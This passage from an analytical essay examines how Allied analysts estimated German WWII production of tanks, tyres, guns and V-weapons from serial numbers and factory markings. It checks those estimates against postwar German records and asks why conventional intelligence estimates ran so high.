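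Whatever their exact calculation was, the analysts also made a separate estimate from engine numbers, which came from only two manufacturers.

### Who made it?

The bombing planners also needed to know which firm had made each item. This became harder after 1940, because the Germans replaced makers' names on tanks with arbitrary three-letter codes for security. Old Military Markings' *German WWII Ordnance Codes*, a collectors' reference, gives the dates of the secret lists that explained the codes. The list for aaa to azz came out in November 1940, and the last list collectors have found, for oaa to ozz, came out in October 1944.

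These codes had no key. Someone had simply assigned letters to firms, so analysts had to identify each firm separately. Old Military Markings quotes a handbook's claim that Allied intelligence never broke the system despite concerted efforts. That may be true of the whole list, which covered thousands of suppliers, including makers of saddlebags. But only a few firms assembled tanks, and Ruggles and Brodie describe four ways of recognising them.

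The simplest method was to look at the nameplate. Some firms used copper plates and others plastic, steel or zinc, and each had its own style of lettering. Most kept the same kind of plate when they replaced their names with codes. Krupp's plant at Magdeburg filed its name and trademark off the old plates and stamped "bqo" in their place.

If a firm had replaced its name with a code on its plates, the analysts could still identify it by its block of chassis numbers. Tanks from before 1941 had both a maker's name and a chassis number, so the analysts knew which firms had used which blocks. A tank with a coded plate and a number from the same block probably came from the same firm.

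Inspectors' stamps were a third clue. The German army had one or more inspectors at each assembly plant, and each stamped a personal number on the tanks that passed. The inspectors' numbers stayed the same when the makers' codes were introduced. Finally, a few tank log books gave the assembler's name in full. The chassis number in the book showed which block of numbers belonged to that firm, even if the tank was missing.

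The analysts took several of these steps in a row to trace a V-2 part to Polte in Magdeburg, going from an inspector's stamp to the code "aux" to the older symbol "P*". *German Ordnance Codes* (2026) supports the middle of this chain. It lists "aux" as Polte's Magdeburg works, and "auy" and "auz" as the firm's plants at Grüneberg and Arnstadt. The analysts had therefore identified the right plant as well as the right company.

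The other steps were riskier than they look. Heidler explains in *Small Arms Review* that Germany had used "P" on ammunition as a cover during its secret rearmament. A number after the letter stood for the real maker. A cartridge case marked "P131" came from a factory in Berlin, and an analyst who read every "P" as Polte would have misidentified it. The London analysts had a better reason for their identification, since they knew that the firm behind "P*" had once been the only maker of certain special shells.

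Inspectors' stamps had a similar problem, because a stamp could identify the army's acceptance office without identifying the factory. According to a collector in the forum thread *Luftwaffe ordnance Waffenamt codes/manufacturers list?*, these offices were mostly inside large companies but also approved goods from other firms nearby. The ambiguity would matter less for a tank, which had its own assembly plant and inspectors, than for a small component.

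### Gearboxes

After the first tank report, the analysts examined captured tanks more closely and found better numbers on the gearboxes. For each type of tank, these ran in one or two unbroken series. The analysts did not have to allow for partly used blocks of 100 numbers, so a small sample was enough. To estimate tank production from gearbox production, they only had to subtract an allowance for replacement gearboxes.

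Gearbox numbers also made it much easier to keep an estimate up to date. A new Panther's gearbox number showed how far production had got for the Panther as a whole. Its chassis number showed only how far one factory had got with one model, so the analysts needed more tanks to track the other factories.

When analysts also knew when tanks were built, one tank from each of two dates could be enough to estimate production between them. Suppose a Panther built in August has gearbox number 3,000 and another built in November has number 4,000. The gearbox makers produced about 1,000 gearboxes in those three months. If a tenth went to repair depots, the factories built about 900 tanks. The dates remove most of the uncertainty that makes a single undated number nearly useless. The remaining uncertainty comes mainly from gearboxes that sat in storage or went into tanks out of order.

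By January 1945, the analysts knew how many Panthers Germany had produced in November 1944.

They used radiators, turret motors and tank guns in the same way. Each additional series gave them another check and reduced the number of tanks they had to examine. Artillery was also convenient, because a gun could have as many as six components with serial numbers. The numbering of finished V-1 flying bombs was too complicated to work out from the few they had, so the analysts had to rely on components such as fuel controls and air grids.

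### Two Panthers and their wheels

The most ambitious use of components was a study of Panther wheels. Shortly before the Normandy landings of June 1944, rumours that Germany was building Panthers in large numbers worried army intelligence. The British and Americans had only two Panthers to examine, one from the Soviet Union and one that their own forces had captured.

The Panther's wheels had rubber tyres, and the analysts already knew how German firms numbered tyre moulds. Each firm usually started at 1 for each size and continued without gaps. The number was cut into the inside of the mould, so it appeared raised on every tyre from that mould. In their earlier work on truck and aircraft tyres, the analysts had estimated how many moulds a firm had for each size. They then asked British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could make in a day, and used the two figures to work out the firm's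 capacity.

Ruggles and Brodie count 48 tyres on the Soviet-supplied tank, all from one plant. The mould numbers ran from 1 to 9, and each appeared between three and eight times. The plant almost certainly had nine moulds, because if there had been a tenth, used as often as the others, the chance of finding none of its tyres among the 48 would have been under 1 per cent.

The tyres on the other tank came from three firms. About 20 came from one firm, and the highest mould number on them was 77. From this the analysts estimated that the firm had 80 moulds, which agrees with Goodman's formula. The formula assumes that each item can appear only once in a sample, but one mould can make several of the tyres on a tank. Allowing for this changes the estimate by less than one mould.

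Ruggles and Brodie also say how far off the estimate of 80 moulds could be. If there were no gaps in the numbering, the firm had at least 77 moulds, so 80 was at most 4 per cent too high. They put the odds at 13 in 14 that it was less than 10 per cent too low. They seem to have reached these odds by supposing that the firm had 88 moulds, 10 per cent more than 80. The chance that all 20 tyres came from the first 77 would then be (77/88)^20, which is 7 per cent, or about one in 14.

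The analysts estimated the moulds of the other two firms similarly. They then converted moulds into tanks in two ways:

- British wheel manufacturers estimated how many wheels the moulds could produce. The analysts set aside a percentage for replacements and assumed that the rest went onto new tanks.
- The analysts counted the moulds for Mark III, Mark IV and Mark VI wheels and compared them with production estimates they had already made from serial numbers. This gave a ratio of tanks to moulds, which they applied to the Panther.

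The results were similar, and the analysts settled on 270 Panthers a month by February 1944. Ruggles and Brodie give the actual figure as 276.

Part of this accuracy was luck. The estimate of 80 moulds was solid, but the conversion to tanks required the wheel plants to be working at full capacity and the tank factories to be using the wheels as fast as they arrived. At 80 per cent capacity, the plants could have supplied wheels for only about 216 tanks a month, and the first method would still have given 270. The ratio method was less exposed to this problem because the ratio already included any idle time at the plants making wheels for other tanks. It only required the Panther moulds to be about as busy as the rest. The agreement between the two methods is therefore evidence for the conversion, but not for the number of moulds, which both methods used.

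Two tanks also gave the analysts only a small sample of suppliers. A factory probably fitted each tank with wheels from recent deliveries, so 48 tyres from one tank are less informative than one tyre from each of 48 tanks. The Soviet-supplied Panther had tyres from only one plant, while the other had tyres from three. If a fourth firm was making Panther wheels, the analysts could easily have missed it.

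The German total for February is also less certain than it looks. *Panther production volumes and chassis numbers* reports that the army accepted 256 tanks that month, but its figures for the individual makers add up to 266. An estimate of 270 is within 6 per cent of all three totals.

Ruggles and Brodie describe the Panther as having eight axles with six wheels each, or 48 wheels, but other descriptions give it 32. If the analysts divided the supply of wheels by 48 when they should have divided by 32, the moulds could have supplied about 405 tanks a month, and the estimate of 270 was close only because some other error cancelled this one. Alternatively, the analysts may have used the right number in 1944 and the article may describe the wheels wrongly. A simple misprint is unlikely, because the article mentions 48 tyres more than once.

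The captured tank's origin is also odd. Ruggles and Brodie say it came from Sicily and was probably assembled in February 1944, but the fighting there had ended the previous August. According to Tank Archives' *Panther's Ins and Outs* (2023), a British intelligence report of March 1944 said that Panthers had been seen only on the Eastern Front, and the British captured their first in Italy that July.

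The tank most likely came from mainland Italy. *Panthers tested in 1944*, a discussion on a military history forum, quotes the tank historian Thomas Jentz on a German battalion that took 76 Panthers to fight the Allied landing at Anzio in early February 1944. The Allies knocked out one of them on 23 May. If this was the tank studied, they had two weeks to get it to England and finish the study before the Normandy landings, which seems very tight. A contributor to the discussion suspects that the Allies had already captured at least one Panther at Anzio in March. That would have left more time, but he has not found a record of what happened to it.

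### From the factory to the front

The date of assembly matters to the wheel estimate because it determines which month's production the 270 should be compared with. The place of capture makes no difference. Tank chassis showed only the year of assembly, and late in the war some lacked even that, so the analysts had to work out the month from dates on the components.

In an example from Ruggles and Brodie, troops capture a tank in December 1944, and the inspection dates on its parts run from June to October. The factory probably assembled it in November, provided that none of the dated parts is a replacement. The pipeline time from assembly to the front is then about a month, and some of the parts were made as much as five months before assembly. Planners needed both figures. If they bombed a component plant, tanks could keep leaving the assembly line until the stock of that component ran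 out.

This method can easily make a tank look too old. Every original part is older than the finished tank, and an analyst who misses the newest part will put the assembly date too early. A replacement part can make the tank look newer than it is.

The Soviet-supplied Panther shows how large the error could be. The analysts dated it to March 1943. A British trial report, transcribed in Tank and AFV News' *From the Vault* (2015), identifies a Panther sent from Russia as number 213101. The site found in one of Jentz's books that a factory in Hanover had built that tank in June 1943. *Panther production volumes and chassis numbers* also puts it in June, but only by one number, since May's production ended at 213100. This was probably the tank the analysts dated, because *Panthers tested in 1944* identifies no other Panther that reached Britain before the Normandy landings. If so, their date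 was about three months too early.

An error of that size on the other tank would have spoiled the comparison with German records. The army accepted 209 Panthers in November 1943 and 345 in May 1944, so an estimate of 270 would have been 29 per cent too high for one month and 22 per cent too low for the other. A smaller error would have made little difference, because the monthly figure stayed between 256 and 311 from December to April.

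Ammunition was simpler to date because each round was marked with the day it was assembled. The analysts could subtract that date from the date of capture to get the round's age. The newest rounds in a captured dump gave the shortest time in which ammunition could reach the front, and the older ones showed how long supplies had been waiting. The analysts used these ages to test the reports of an ammunition shortage, though they could not tell from the ages whether the shells were in the right place.

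V-2 rockets were numbered in a simple continuous series, and workers had stencilled or stamped the number on several components, so it often survived the impact. But the rockets had no assembly date. The analysts knew only that a rocket was assembled after its newest dated part was made and before the day it fell. Because Germany was firing the rockets soon after production, these limits were close together. The V-2 reports were eventually only about two weeks behind the production they described.

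## How close did the estimates come to German records?

After the war, the Allies obtained the German production statistics kept by Albert Speer's armaments ministry. Ruggles and Brodie checked the wartime estimates against these figures, and writers still rely on their results. Both had worked on the estimates, and they chose which comparisons to publish.

The table shows how the estimates fared for everything except tanks, which come later. A plus sign means that the estimate was too high.

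| Equipment and period | Estimate from markings | German figure | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tyres per month, early 1943 | 175,500 | 186,100 | −6% |
| Trucks, 1942 | 97,300 | 79,827 | +22% |
| Half-tracks, 1941–44 | 48,900 | 52,691 | −7% |
| Pak 40 anti-tank guns, 1942 | 2,200 | 2,112 | +4% |
| KwK 40 tank guns, 1944 | 3,300 | 3,360 | −2% |
| KwK 42 tank guns, 1944 | 3,350 | 4,210 | −20% |
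| Assault guns, 1942 | not given | not given | −71% |
| Assault guns, 1943 | not given | not given | −62% |
| V-1 flying bombs, up to the first launch | 13,000 | about 12,000 | +8% |
| V-1 flying bombs, June and July 1944 | 18,000 | 6,000 at most | at least +200% |
| V-2 rockets, up to mid-September 1944 | 670 | 1,900 | −65% |
| V-2 rockets, mid-September 1944 to mid-February 1945 | 3,530 | 3,300 | +7% |

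The German figures for the V-1 come from documents and interviews. The ministry had V-1 statistics, but they differed greatly from the reports of individual assembly plants.

### Tyres, vehicles and guns

For most ordinary equipment, the errors were too small to affect the decisions that depended on the estimates. An error of 6 per cent in tyre production, for example, was acceptable for planners deciding whether to bomb the tyre industry. Conventional intelligence had put German tyre production at between 900,000 and 1.2 million a month, roughly five to six times the true figure, and truck production at about 200,000 a year, two and a half times the ministry's figure.

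That 6 per cent slightly understates the errors, because the analysts were 8 per cent too low for truck and car tyres and 8 per cent too high for aircraft tyres, which partly cancelled out. The comparison is also inexact, because the estimate covers January to March 1943, while the German figure is a monthly average for the whole year. Ruggles and Brodie say that production was steady throughout 1943, but a rise of a few per cent after March would explain much of the difference.

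The estimates for individual tyre plants were less accurate and tended to be slightly high, probably because the firms numbered motorcycle tyres in the same series. But they put the firms in the right order of importance, which was what the bombing planners mainly needed.

The half-track estimates were 7 per cent too low for 1941, 6 per cent too low for 1942, almost exactly right for 1943 and 15 per cent too low for 1944. The analysts issued that report in March 1945, so the most likely explanation is that many vehicles built in the last months of 1944 had had little chance to reach the front and be captured.

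The weakest of the three gun estimates was for the KwK 42, the Panther's main gun. A comparison with tank production could have exposed the mistake. *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* (2016), an enthusiast's compilation from books by Thomas Jentz, Walter Spielberger and others, lists 3,793 Panthers built in 1944. The estimated 3,350 guns would have been too few to arm them.

The errors for trucks are harder to explain. The analysts' estimates were about 15 per cent too high for light trucks, 17 per cent too high for medium trucks and 55 per cent too high for heavy ones. But when Ruggles and Brodie compared some of the estimates for individual plants with the plants' own records, almost none was too high. They suggest that the ministry's total included only trucks made for direct military use.

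This explanation is plausible because a factory that also sold trucks to civilians would probably have numbered them in the same series, so an estimate from serial numbers would include them. It would account for the whole difference only if the ministry left out about 17,500 trucks, or 18 per cent of the estimated total. Ruggles and Brodie have no figures for civilian trucks to confirm this, and the plants whose records they saw may not have been typical.

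### Three months of tank production

Ruggles and Brodie compare three sets of monthly figures for tanks. The conventional estimates come from Munitions Record No. 24, dated 10 August 1942, which gave the combined view of American and British intelligence.

| Month | Estimate from markings | Conventional estimate | Speer Ministry figure | Error, markings | Error, conventional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
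| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 | +39% | +720% |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 | −10% | +472% |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 | −4% | +353% |

The estimates from markings were far more accurate in every row, though one was still off by 39 per cent. Part of that error may come from dating, since a chassis showed its year of assembly but not the month. Ruggles and Brodie introduce the figures as average monthly production, and the estimates for single months may be points on a smoothed trend.

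The conventional intelligence estimates in this comparison date from several months before sustained work on markings began, but later ones were no more accurate. When the analysts finished their first tank report, the accepted figure for 1942 production was still about 18,000 tanks, or 1,500 a month, while the report estimated 3,400 for the year.

### "246 against 245"

Popular accounts often describe a much more precise result. In the usual version, statisticians estimated that Germany had made 246 tanks a month between June 1940 and September 1942, the conventional intelligence estimate was about 1,400, and German records later showed 245. Writers who repeat this tend to cite a July 2006 Guardian article by Gavyn Davies. Another version gives 256 and 255 instead of 246 and 245, which looks like a copying error.

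All three numbers in the usual version match the column averages in the table above, which are 246.7 for the estimates from markings, 1,367 for the conventional estimates and 245 for the German figures. The claim is therefore almost certainly based on only three months of data, although the period given is 28 months long.

The near-perfect match comes from errors that cancel out. The estimates from markings were 47 tanks too high in June 1940, 27 too low in June 1941 and 15 too low in August 1942, a total of only five too many. The average miss in either direction was about 30 tanks a month, or 12 per cent of average production, which is far more than one tank. That is still a good result for analysts working from captured log books and repair records, and the conventional estimates missed by an average of more than 1,100 a month.

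### Did the textbook formula produce these figures?

The same accounts usually attribute the estimates to the formula m + m/k − 1. Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II* explains how to add the average gap to the highest serial number, says that the Allied mathematicians "used precisely this method", and then gives the three-month table. Clark and colleagues also reprint the table and say that the Allies derived the formula.

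The first tank report can't have worked this way, because its chassis numbers came in partly used blocks, and the main difficulty was estimating how full these were. The report put total German tank production at no more than 14,000. Even if the makers had numbered all these tanks in one unbroken series, the formula would have added only about 11 to the highest of the roughly 1,200 numbers in the sample. But if the analysts had thought the blocks were 75 per cent full when they were 80 per cent full, their total would have been too low by more than 900 tanks.

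The formula also gives only a total, not a monthly rate.

Later reports used gearbox numbers, which ran in an unbroken sequence and so suited the formula better, but Ruggles and Brodie don't say whether the figures in the three-month table draw on them. They describe adding an average gap to the highest number only in the study of Panther wheel moulds.

### A partial outside check

*German Tank Monthly Acceptances* allows a rough check on the tank figures, independent of Ruggles and Brodie. It lists the tanks that the German army accepted each month but leaves out the Czech-designed Panzer 38(t), which was still in production in 1940 and 1941, so it is little use for the first two months in the table. For August 1942, after the last 38(t) tanks had been built, it gives 323 tanks of the types it covers, compared with the ministry's 342. These totals differ by 6 per cent and the estimate of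 327 lies between them, so it is unclear whether the estimate was slightly too high or too low.

The first tank report was less accurate by this check. Its estimate of 3,400 tanks for the whole of 1942 was about 14 per cent below the list's total of 3,951, and somewhat further below if the missing 38(t) tanks are added. It was still much closer than the accepted figure of 18,000.

The three-month table also seems not to use the first report's figures. A total of 3,400 for the year is 283 a month, but the table has 327 for August. The army accepted 323 tanks that month, slightly below the monthly average for 1942, so unusually high output does not explain the difference. The 327 estimate probably comes from a later report, after the analysts had collected more markings. If so, the table shows how accurate the method became, and the figures commanders first received were less accurate.

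The list does support Ruggles and Brodie's figures on who built the Panther. The analysts had estimated each firm's share of production in 1944:

| Maker | Estimate from markings | Ruggles and Brodie's German figure | *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAN | 40% | 35% | 36% |
| Daimler-Benz | 29% | 31% | 31% |
| MNH, Hanover | 28% | 31% | 32% |
| Other | 3% | 3% | under 1% |

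The analysts somewhat overrated MAN, but they correctly identified the three firms that mattered and saw that none of them dominated production.

### Assault guns

In each of the three largest failures in the comparison, the numbers the analysts had did not match the weapons they were trying to count. Sampling error, which the textbook formulas measure, had little to do with these failures.

The assault gun, or *Sturmgeschütz*, was an armoured vehicle without a turret, built on a tank chassis. The analysts' estimates of its production were 18 per cent too low for 1940 and 1941, 71 per cent too low for 1942 and 62 per cent too low for 1943.

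This happened because field teams concentrated on tanks and neglected assault guns. Ruggles and Brodie recall that one collector was known for being "Panther-happy". As a result, the analysts had no markings from many types of assault gun, and a series with no recorded numbers is left out of the estimate entirely.

The error was large in absolute terms. *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* lists 792 assault guns for 1942 and about 3,200 for 1943, including versions with a howitzer or a Mark IV chassis. If the ministry's figures were similar, the analysts estimated only about 230 and 1,200, and missed roughly 2,500 vehicles over the two years. In 1943 assault guns made up more than a third of the tanks and assault guns on the list. An estimate of Germany's total armoured strength based on the analysts' figures would have been more than a fifth too low for that year, even if their tank figures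 had been perfect.

The analysts knew that the assault gun estimates were doubtful, and their estimates of gun production, made at the same time, contradicted them. The gun production estimates reflected the true level of assault gun production, but the analysts did not adopt them. Ruggles and Brodie do not explain why, and report only that the collection problem was never fixed and that tanks continued to get more attention.

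### Flying bombs

The analysts estimated that Germany had made 13,000 V-1 flying bombs by the time it launched the first one at England in June 1944, close to the actual figure of about 12,000. For June and July, however, they estimated production of 18,000, when the true number was probably no more than 6,000.

The V-1 estimates were based on counts of components, most of which were never assembled because of a sheet-metal shortage. Ruggles and Brodie argue that the error would eventually have come to light. The component plants would presumably have cut production once unused parts piled up, and the estimates would have fallen too. But V-1 production lasted only about three months after the shortage began.

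The shortage may not explain everything. Germany planned to make at most 6,000 V-1s a month, or 12,000 in two months, so the estimate was 50 percent higher than the plan. Unless the component plants were well ahead of schedule or were making many spares, the estimate was too high even as a count of components.

### Test rockets

In their first V-2 report, the analysts estimated that Germany had made at least 670 rockets by mid-September 1944. The true figure was 1,900. Germany had used many of the early rockets in tests and numbered them separately from the ones it fired at England and Belgium. The analysts were examining rockets fired at those targets, so they had no numbers from the test series.

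The estimate of 670 was 65 per cent too low for everything the factory had made. It may have been fairly accurate for the number of rockets Germany had built for use against cities, but Ruggles and Brodie do not say how many of the 1,900 were test rockets.

The later V-2 estimates were much better:

| Period | Estimate | German figure | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-September to 29 October 1944 | 1,030 | 900 | +14% |
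| 29 October to 24 November 1944 | 700 | 600 | +17% |
| 24 November 1944 to mid-January 1945 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 |
| Mid-January to mid-February 1945 | 700 | 700 | 0 |

The two exact matches are exact only to the nearest hundred, because all the German figures are in round hundreds. A matching estimate of 700 could still be off by 50, or 7 per cent. Luck probably helped as well. The most complete V-2 study had 25 cases, and with a sample of that size Goodman's estimator would have a standard deviation of about 125 rockets if the rockets fired at England and Belgium had reached number 3,300.

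Elsewhere in their article, Ruggles and Brodie call the V-2 estimates "completely reliable". That is true of the later estimates, within the limits of the data, but the first report missed 1,230 rockets.

### How far the check can be trusted

Ruggles and Brodie also chart each estimate against the corresponding German figure. They plot every type or model separately for each year because errors tend to cancel out in larger totals. Totals for several years would have made the estimates look more accurate. They conclude that for more than 90 per cent of the estimates, the errors were too small to undermine the analysis.

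This figure is hard to interpret because they do not say how large an error would have been too large, or how many estimates they counted. The acceptable error would also depend on how the estimate was used. Planners could still use an estimate 20 per cent too low to decide which factory to bomb, but the same error might be dangerous for a commander preparing for a battle.

They add that all the large errors on the chart were underestimates. The chart covers seven kinds of equipment but not the V-1, for which the June and July 1944 estimate was at least three times too high. The 55 per cent overestimate for heavy trucks doesn't fit the pattern well either. Analysts would estimate too few weapons if they had no markings from a series, and too many if they counted surplus components.

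Gaps and uncertainties in the German figures also limit the check. Ruggles and Brodie could get complete truck figures for only one year, and they lacked official totals for some of the guns whose production they had estimated. For the V-1, they had to rely on the evidence they judged most believable. Small differences between an estimate and a German figure therefore may not be errors in the estimate.

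The biggest gap in the evidence is for tanks, the weapon for which the method is famous. The three-month table ends in August 1942. Ruggles and Brodie say that later estimates accurately followed the rise in German tank production, but the only tank figures they print for that period are for the Panther. They give no comparison for total tank production in 1943 or 1944, when the Allies were fighting in Italy and France and most needed to know how many tanks Germany was making.

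## Why were conventional intelligence estimates so much too high?

When the analysts finished their first tank report, the accepted Allied estimate of Germany's total tank production was about 40,000. The report put it at no more than 14,000. The accepted figures for tank production in 1942 (18,000) and for tyres (about a million a month) were also several times too high. If these errors had been random, some estimates should have been far too low.

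### How analysts built the estimates

One method was to take the last reliable pre-war output figure for a German industry and project it forward using British or American wartime experience. This works only if the German industry changed in the same way, and the tyre industry did not. Analysts later found from serial numbers that tyre output fell sharply when firms switched to military types, then recovered to a level well below the peacetime peak, because military tyres are larger and harder to make. Ruggles and Brodie don't explain where the conventional estimate of around a million tyres a month came from, but any projection that assumed wartime growth would have been too high.

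In another method, analysts estimated how many divisions the German army had and multiplied by the equipment that standard tables assigned to each division. British planners also worked from the size of the armed forces. Minutes held by History Commons, an online archive, show that the Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee considered asking each British service how large a force Germany might build. The Ministry of Economic Warfare would then judge whether German industry could sustain forces of that size after meeting minimum civilian needs. Further minutes in the archive include an allowance for exports.

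The ministry could rule out forces too large for German industry to build, but its check could not show that Germany was building the smaller ones. German factories had plenty of machine tools and generally did not run three shifts a day, so they could have made far more than they did.

An American study of German supplies on the Eastern Front records the equipment-table method in detail. Guglielmo lists it as a study by the Research and Analysis Branch, dated 25 March 1942, less than nine months before the same branch's study of captured tyres. It estimated what the German army used up in 1941 rather than factory output, but the two kinds of estimate share many assumptions. The CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point* checks the study against other evidence, mainly the diary of Franz Halder, chief of the German army's general staff.

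The analysts had very little information. They followed the campaign division by division, partly by reading the *New York Times*. To estimate ammunition use, they took the number of rounds the US Army expected a weapon to fire in a day of combat and adapted it to German guns. They estimated fuel use in much the same way, starting from the distances American vehicles covered in the field.

| Quantity | Estimate | Halder's diary and other evidence |
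| --- | --- | --- |
| Divisions at the start of the invasion | 195 | 141 |
| Tanks per panzer division | 430 | 210 |
| Tanks in all | 7,540 | about 3,200 |
| Cars and trucks | 374,000 | 500,000 |
| Ammunition used per day, August 1941 (short tons) | 66,082 | 8,220 |
| Supply trains per day | 275 | 59 (September 1941) |

The largest error probably came from the analysts' unstated assumption that, apart from some loss of whole divisions, the army replaced every tank, truck and gun as soon as it lost one. By 11 September, Halder was recording a 40 per cent fall in tank strength, while the study allowed for losses of only 2.5 per cent. A division that has been fighting for three months may have little more than half of what its equipment table lists.

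The study also shows how two wrong estimates can seem to confirm each other. The analysts compared their estimates of the supplies the army needed and what the railways could carry, and found that the two roughly matched. They were right that the Germans had suffered only temporary and local shortages, but both estimates were four or five times too high.

Errors grow quickly when analysts multiply one assumption by another. If three factors are each 65 per cent too high, their product is about four and a half times the true value. The conventional tank estimate for August 1942 was too high by about the same factor, though nobody has shown that the error arose this way.

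For information on individual factories, the analysts relied mostly on agents and prisoners. Some of their reports were accurate, but the analysts could not tell which. For example, Tank Archives' *Panther Intel* (2019) transcribes a note about new German tanks that the British Military Mission in Moscow sent the Soviet army in July 1943. Prisoners and captured documents had indicated that Germany was re-equipping its regular tank companies with the Panther. This was important and true, but the mission had to label it unconfirmed, like everything else in the note.

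### What the analysts already believed

All three methods required the analyst to choose among assumptions or reports without enough evidence to decide between them. An analyst who expected Germany to be making 1,500 tanks a month could find a growth rate, a loss rate or a prisoner's story that supported roughly that figure.

Ruggles and Brodie think analysts expected high German production because of the quick victories in Poland and France, which Nazi propagandists had turned into a myth of invincibility. This would explain why most of the errors were too high. However, Ruggles and Brodie may be biased, since their own method had just proved more accurate than the alternatives, and they quote no memoranda from the analysts who made the high estimates.

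Some conventional judgements were too low. The supply study underestimated the German army's cars and trucks by a quarter, and its fuel needs by about 40 per cent in the one period the CIA article could check. In January 1942, according to *Economic War*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, the Ministry of Economic Warfare announced that European war production had fallen below its peak of the previous spring and that munitions plants were lying idle. German tank output, at least, was higher in August 1942 than in June 1941. The announcement may have been partly meant to raise morale, but it suggests that not everyone in London overestimated German industry.

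A rough check might have shown that the tank estimate was too high. A year's production of 18,000 tanks would have filled about 42 panzer divisions, even at the supply study's generous figure of 430 tanks per division. The study counted only 18 such divisions in the whole invasion of the Soviet Union. Heavy losses could explain part of the difference, but the Germans would have had to lose tanks at an extraordinary rate to need that many.

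### Why markings did better

German factories put serial numbers on equipment for their own use and the army's. A prisoner might exaggerate to impress an interrogator, and an agent might pass on a rumour, but a worker stamping a gearbox had no reason to exaggerate. An analyst who misunderstood the numbering could still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

A single tank also carried several series of numbers from different factories. If the analysts had misread the chassis numbers, the engine or gearbox numbers would probably have given a different total and exposed the mistake. The analysts had no comparable check on agents' reports, because two agents who agreed might have heard the same rumour.

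The analysts could also calculate the likely error in an estimate due to chance in which items they had seen, as they did for the Panther wheel moulds. Nobody could have calculated a reliable margin of error for the figure of 18,000 tanks.

Analysts who worked from markings still had preconceptions. They doubted Continental's jumbled month code until they had enough tyres to test it. More markings could correct a wrong guess, whereas more agents' reports mostly added further contradictions. But this only worked if the analysts were willing to accept the correction, and they were unwilling to do so for assault guns.

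### Is the comparison fair?

The three-month tank comparison favors the estimates from markings because they were made later. The conventional estimates date from August 1942, so the last of them was for the current month. The estimates from markings were made after the Allies had captured log books and repair records in North Africa, so they should have been more accurate even if the two methods had been equally good.

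However, extra time hardly improved the conventional estimate. Ruggles and Brodie don't date the first tank report, but it followed the tyre work and probably appeared in late 1943 or early 1944. By then, over a year of new reports had lowered the accepted estimate of monthly production in 1942 only from 1,550 tanks to 1,500.

Ruggles and Brodie also chose which conventional figures to quote, and they don't name the source of the 18,000 or the 40,000, so a reader can't check how widely people in London or Washington believed them. The joint American and British estimate of August 1942 is some evidence that people did, since its monthly rate was very similar.

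A looser definition of "tank" would not explain the difference. Adding the assault guns to the tanks that *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* lists for 1942 gives only about 4,700 vehicles, and the conventional estimate is nearly four times as high.

The comparison is also harsh on the conventional analysts, who had to produce figures in June 1940, when the Allies had few captured German tanks and no collection of serial numbers. Commanders also wanted to know what Germany would build the following year, and markings only show what it has already built. Analysts would have needed to project forward even from perfect past totals, although starting from 300 tanks a month would have been much better than starting from 1,500.

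### Decrypts, photographs and prisoners

Ruggles and Brodie's 1947 article could not mention that the Allies had broken Germany's Enigma cipher, because this remained secret until 1974. Stratigery's blog post *Economic Intelligence* asks whether the work on serial numbers was partly a cover for precise production figures obtained from decrypted messages, known as Ultra.

This seems unlikely. Few people had access to Ultra, but if it had supplied reliable tank totals, the combined American and British estimate should not have been more than four times too high. The errors also don't fit a cover story, because analysts who secretly had the German figures would have had no reason to miss well over half of the assault guns or to report three times as many flying bombs as Germany was making.

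It is harder to say how much the decrypts revealed about production. The British codebreaking organisation did report on German tanks. History Commons indexes one of its reports under tanks, weapons production and supply problems, and another under tanks, mechanical problems and enemy strength in the desert war. The index terms don't show whether either report contained output figures. Enigma protected German radio messages, so the codebreakers would not have seen a factory return sent by post or telephone.

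Ultra had a clearer effect on the choice of bombing targets. In the spring of 1944, American air commanders wanted to attack German oil production, while Eisenhower's deputy, Arthur Tedder, preferred railway yards. American bombers hit several oil plants on 12 May. According to Rostow, Tedder was persuaded when decrypts quickly showed that the Germans had given the defence of oil priority even over fighter factories. The decrypts revealed what the Germans most feared losing, so no production estimate was needed.

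Reconnaissance photographs could show a factory growing. Rostow recalls watching the well-known German fighter plants expand in them in 1943, when monthly output of single-engined fighters rose from 381 in January to 1,050 in July. American raids then forced the Germans to disperse production, and output fell to 560 by December. Photographs of a tank plant could similarly have shown a new assembly hall or bomb damage, but they would have given only an indirect idea of how many tanks the plant was producing.

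The contrast between markings and British intelligence can also be exaggerated. Hugh Dalton, the Minister of Economic Warfare, told Parliament in November 1940 that his ministry regularly estimated German economic strength, taking account of captured stocks and the resources of occupied countries (Hansard, 1940). The same ministry had helped to collect the first tyre markings. Bell (2014) argues in a thesis that prisoners, agents and similar sources made a significant contribution to British intelligence, which the fame of the codebreakers has obscured. Their reports were nevertheless a poor basis for estimating total national production.

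### What the estimates changed

Ruggles and Brodie say the tyre report gave the Allies their first firm basis for judging whether the tyre industry was worth bombing. A plant making 20,000 tyres a month would have accounted for 11 per cent of actual output, compared with about 2 per cent of the accepted estimate, so destroying it would have done over five times as much damage as planners thought. But there is little sign of a bombing campaign against tyres. The main arguments Rostow describes were about aircraft plants, oil, railway yards and bridges.

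Ammunition is the best-documented case. Ruggles and Brodie call the measurement of pipeline time "instrumental" in the decision not to attack the ammunition industry. They also say that markings on flying bombs revealed some 50 component makers, too many for that industry to be a good target. Both findings showed planners which industries not to bomb, and neither required an estimate of total output. They relied on the dates and makers' names on the equipment, and popular accounts usually leave these out.

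The warning about the Panther did depend on a production estimate. Ruggles and Brodie say the wheel study, finished shortly before D-Day, gave the Western Allies warning of more Panthers than they had expected. The estimate of 270 a month should have been startling, because Germany had been making about that many tanks of all types combined in June 1941.

The American army seems to have been surprised anyway. *New Heavy Tank*, an article in the January 1944 issue of the US Army magazine Intelligence Bulletin, had introduced the Panther to soldiers as a heavy tank. World of Tanks' *The Chieftain's Hatch*, a games company's history column, argues that American officers therefore expected to meet Panthers only occasionally, like the much rarer Tiger. They had also learned from the Soviets that Panthers served in separate battalions, which suggested that the tank was not a standard type. Unit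 commanders turned down 100 Sherman tanks with a more powerful 76 mm gun because they would complicate supply and training, and the tanks stayed in Britain on D-Day. By late June, American forces in Normandy were asking for them.

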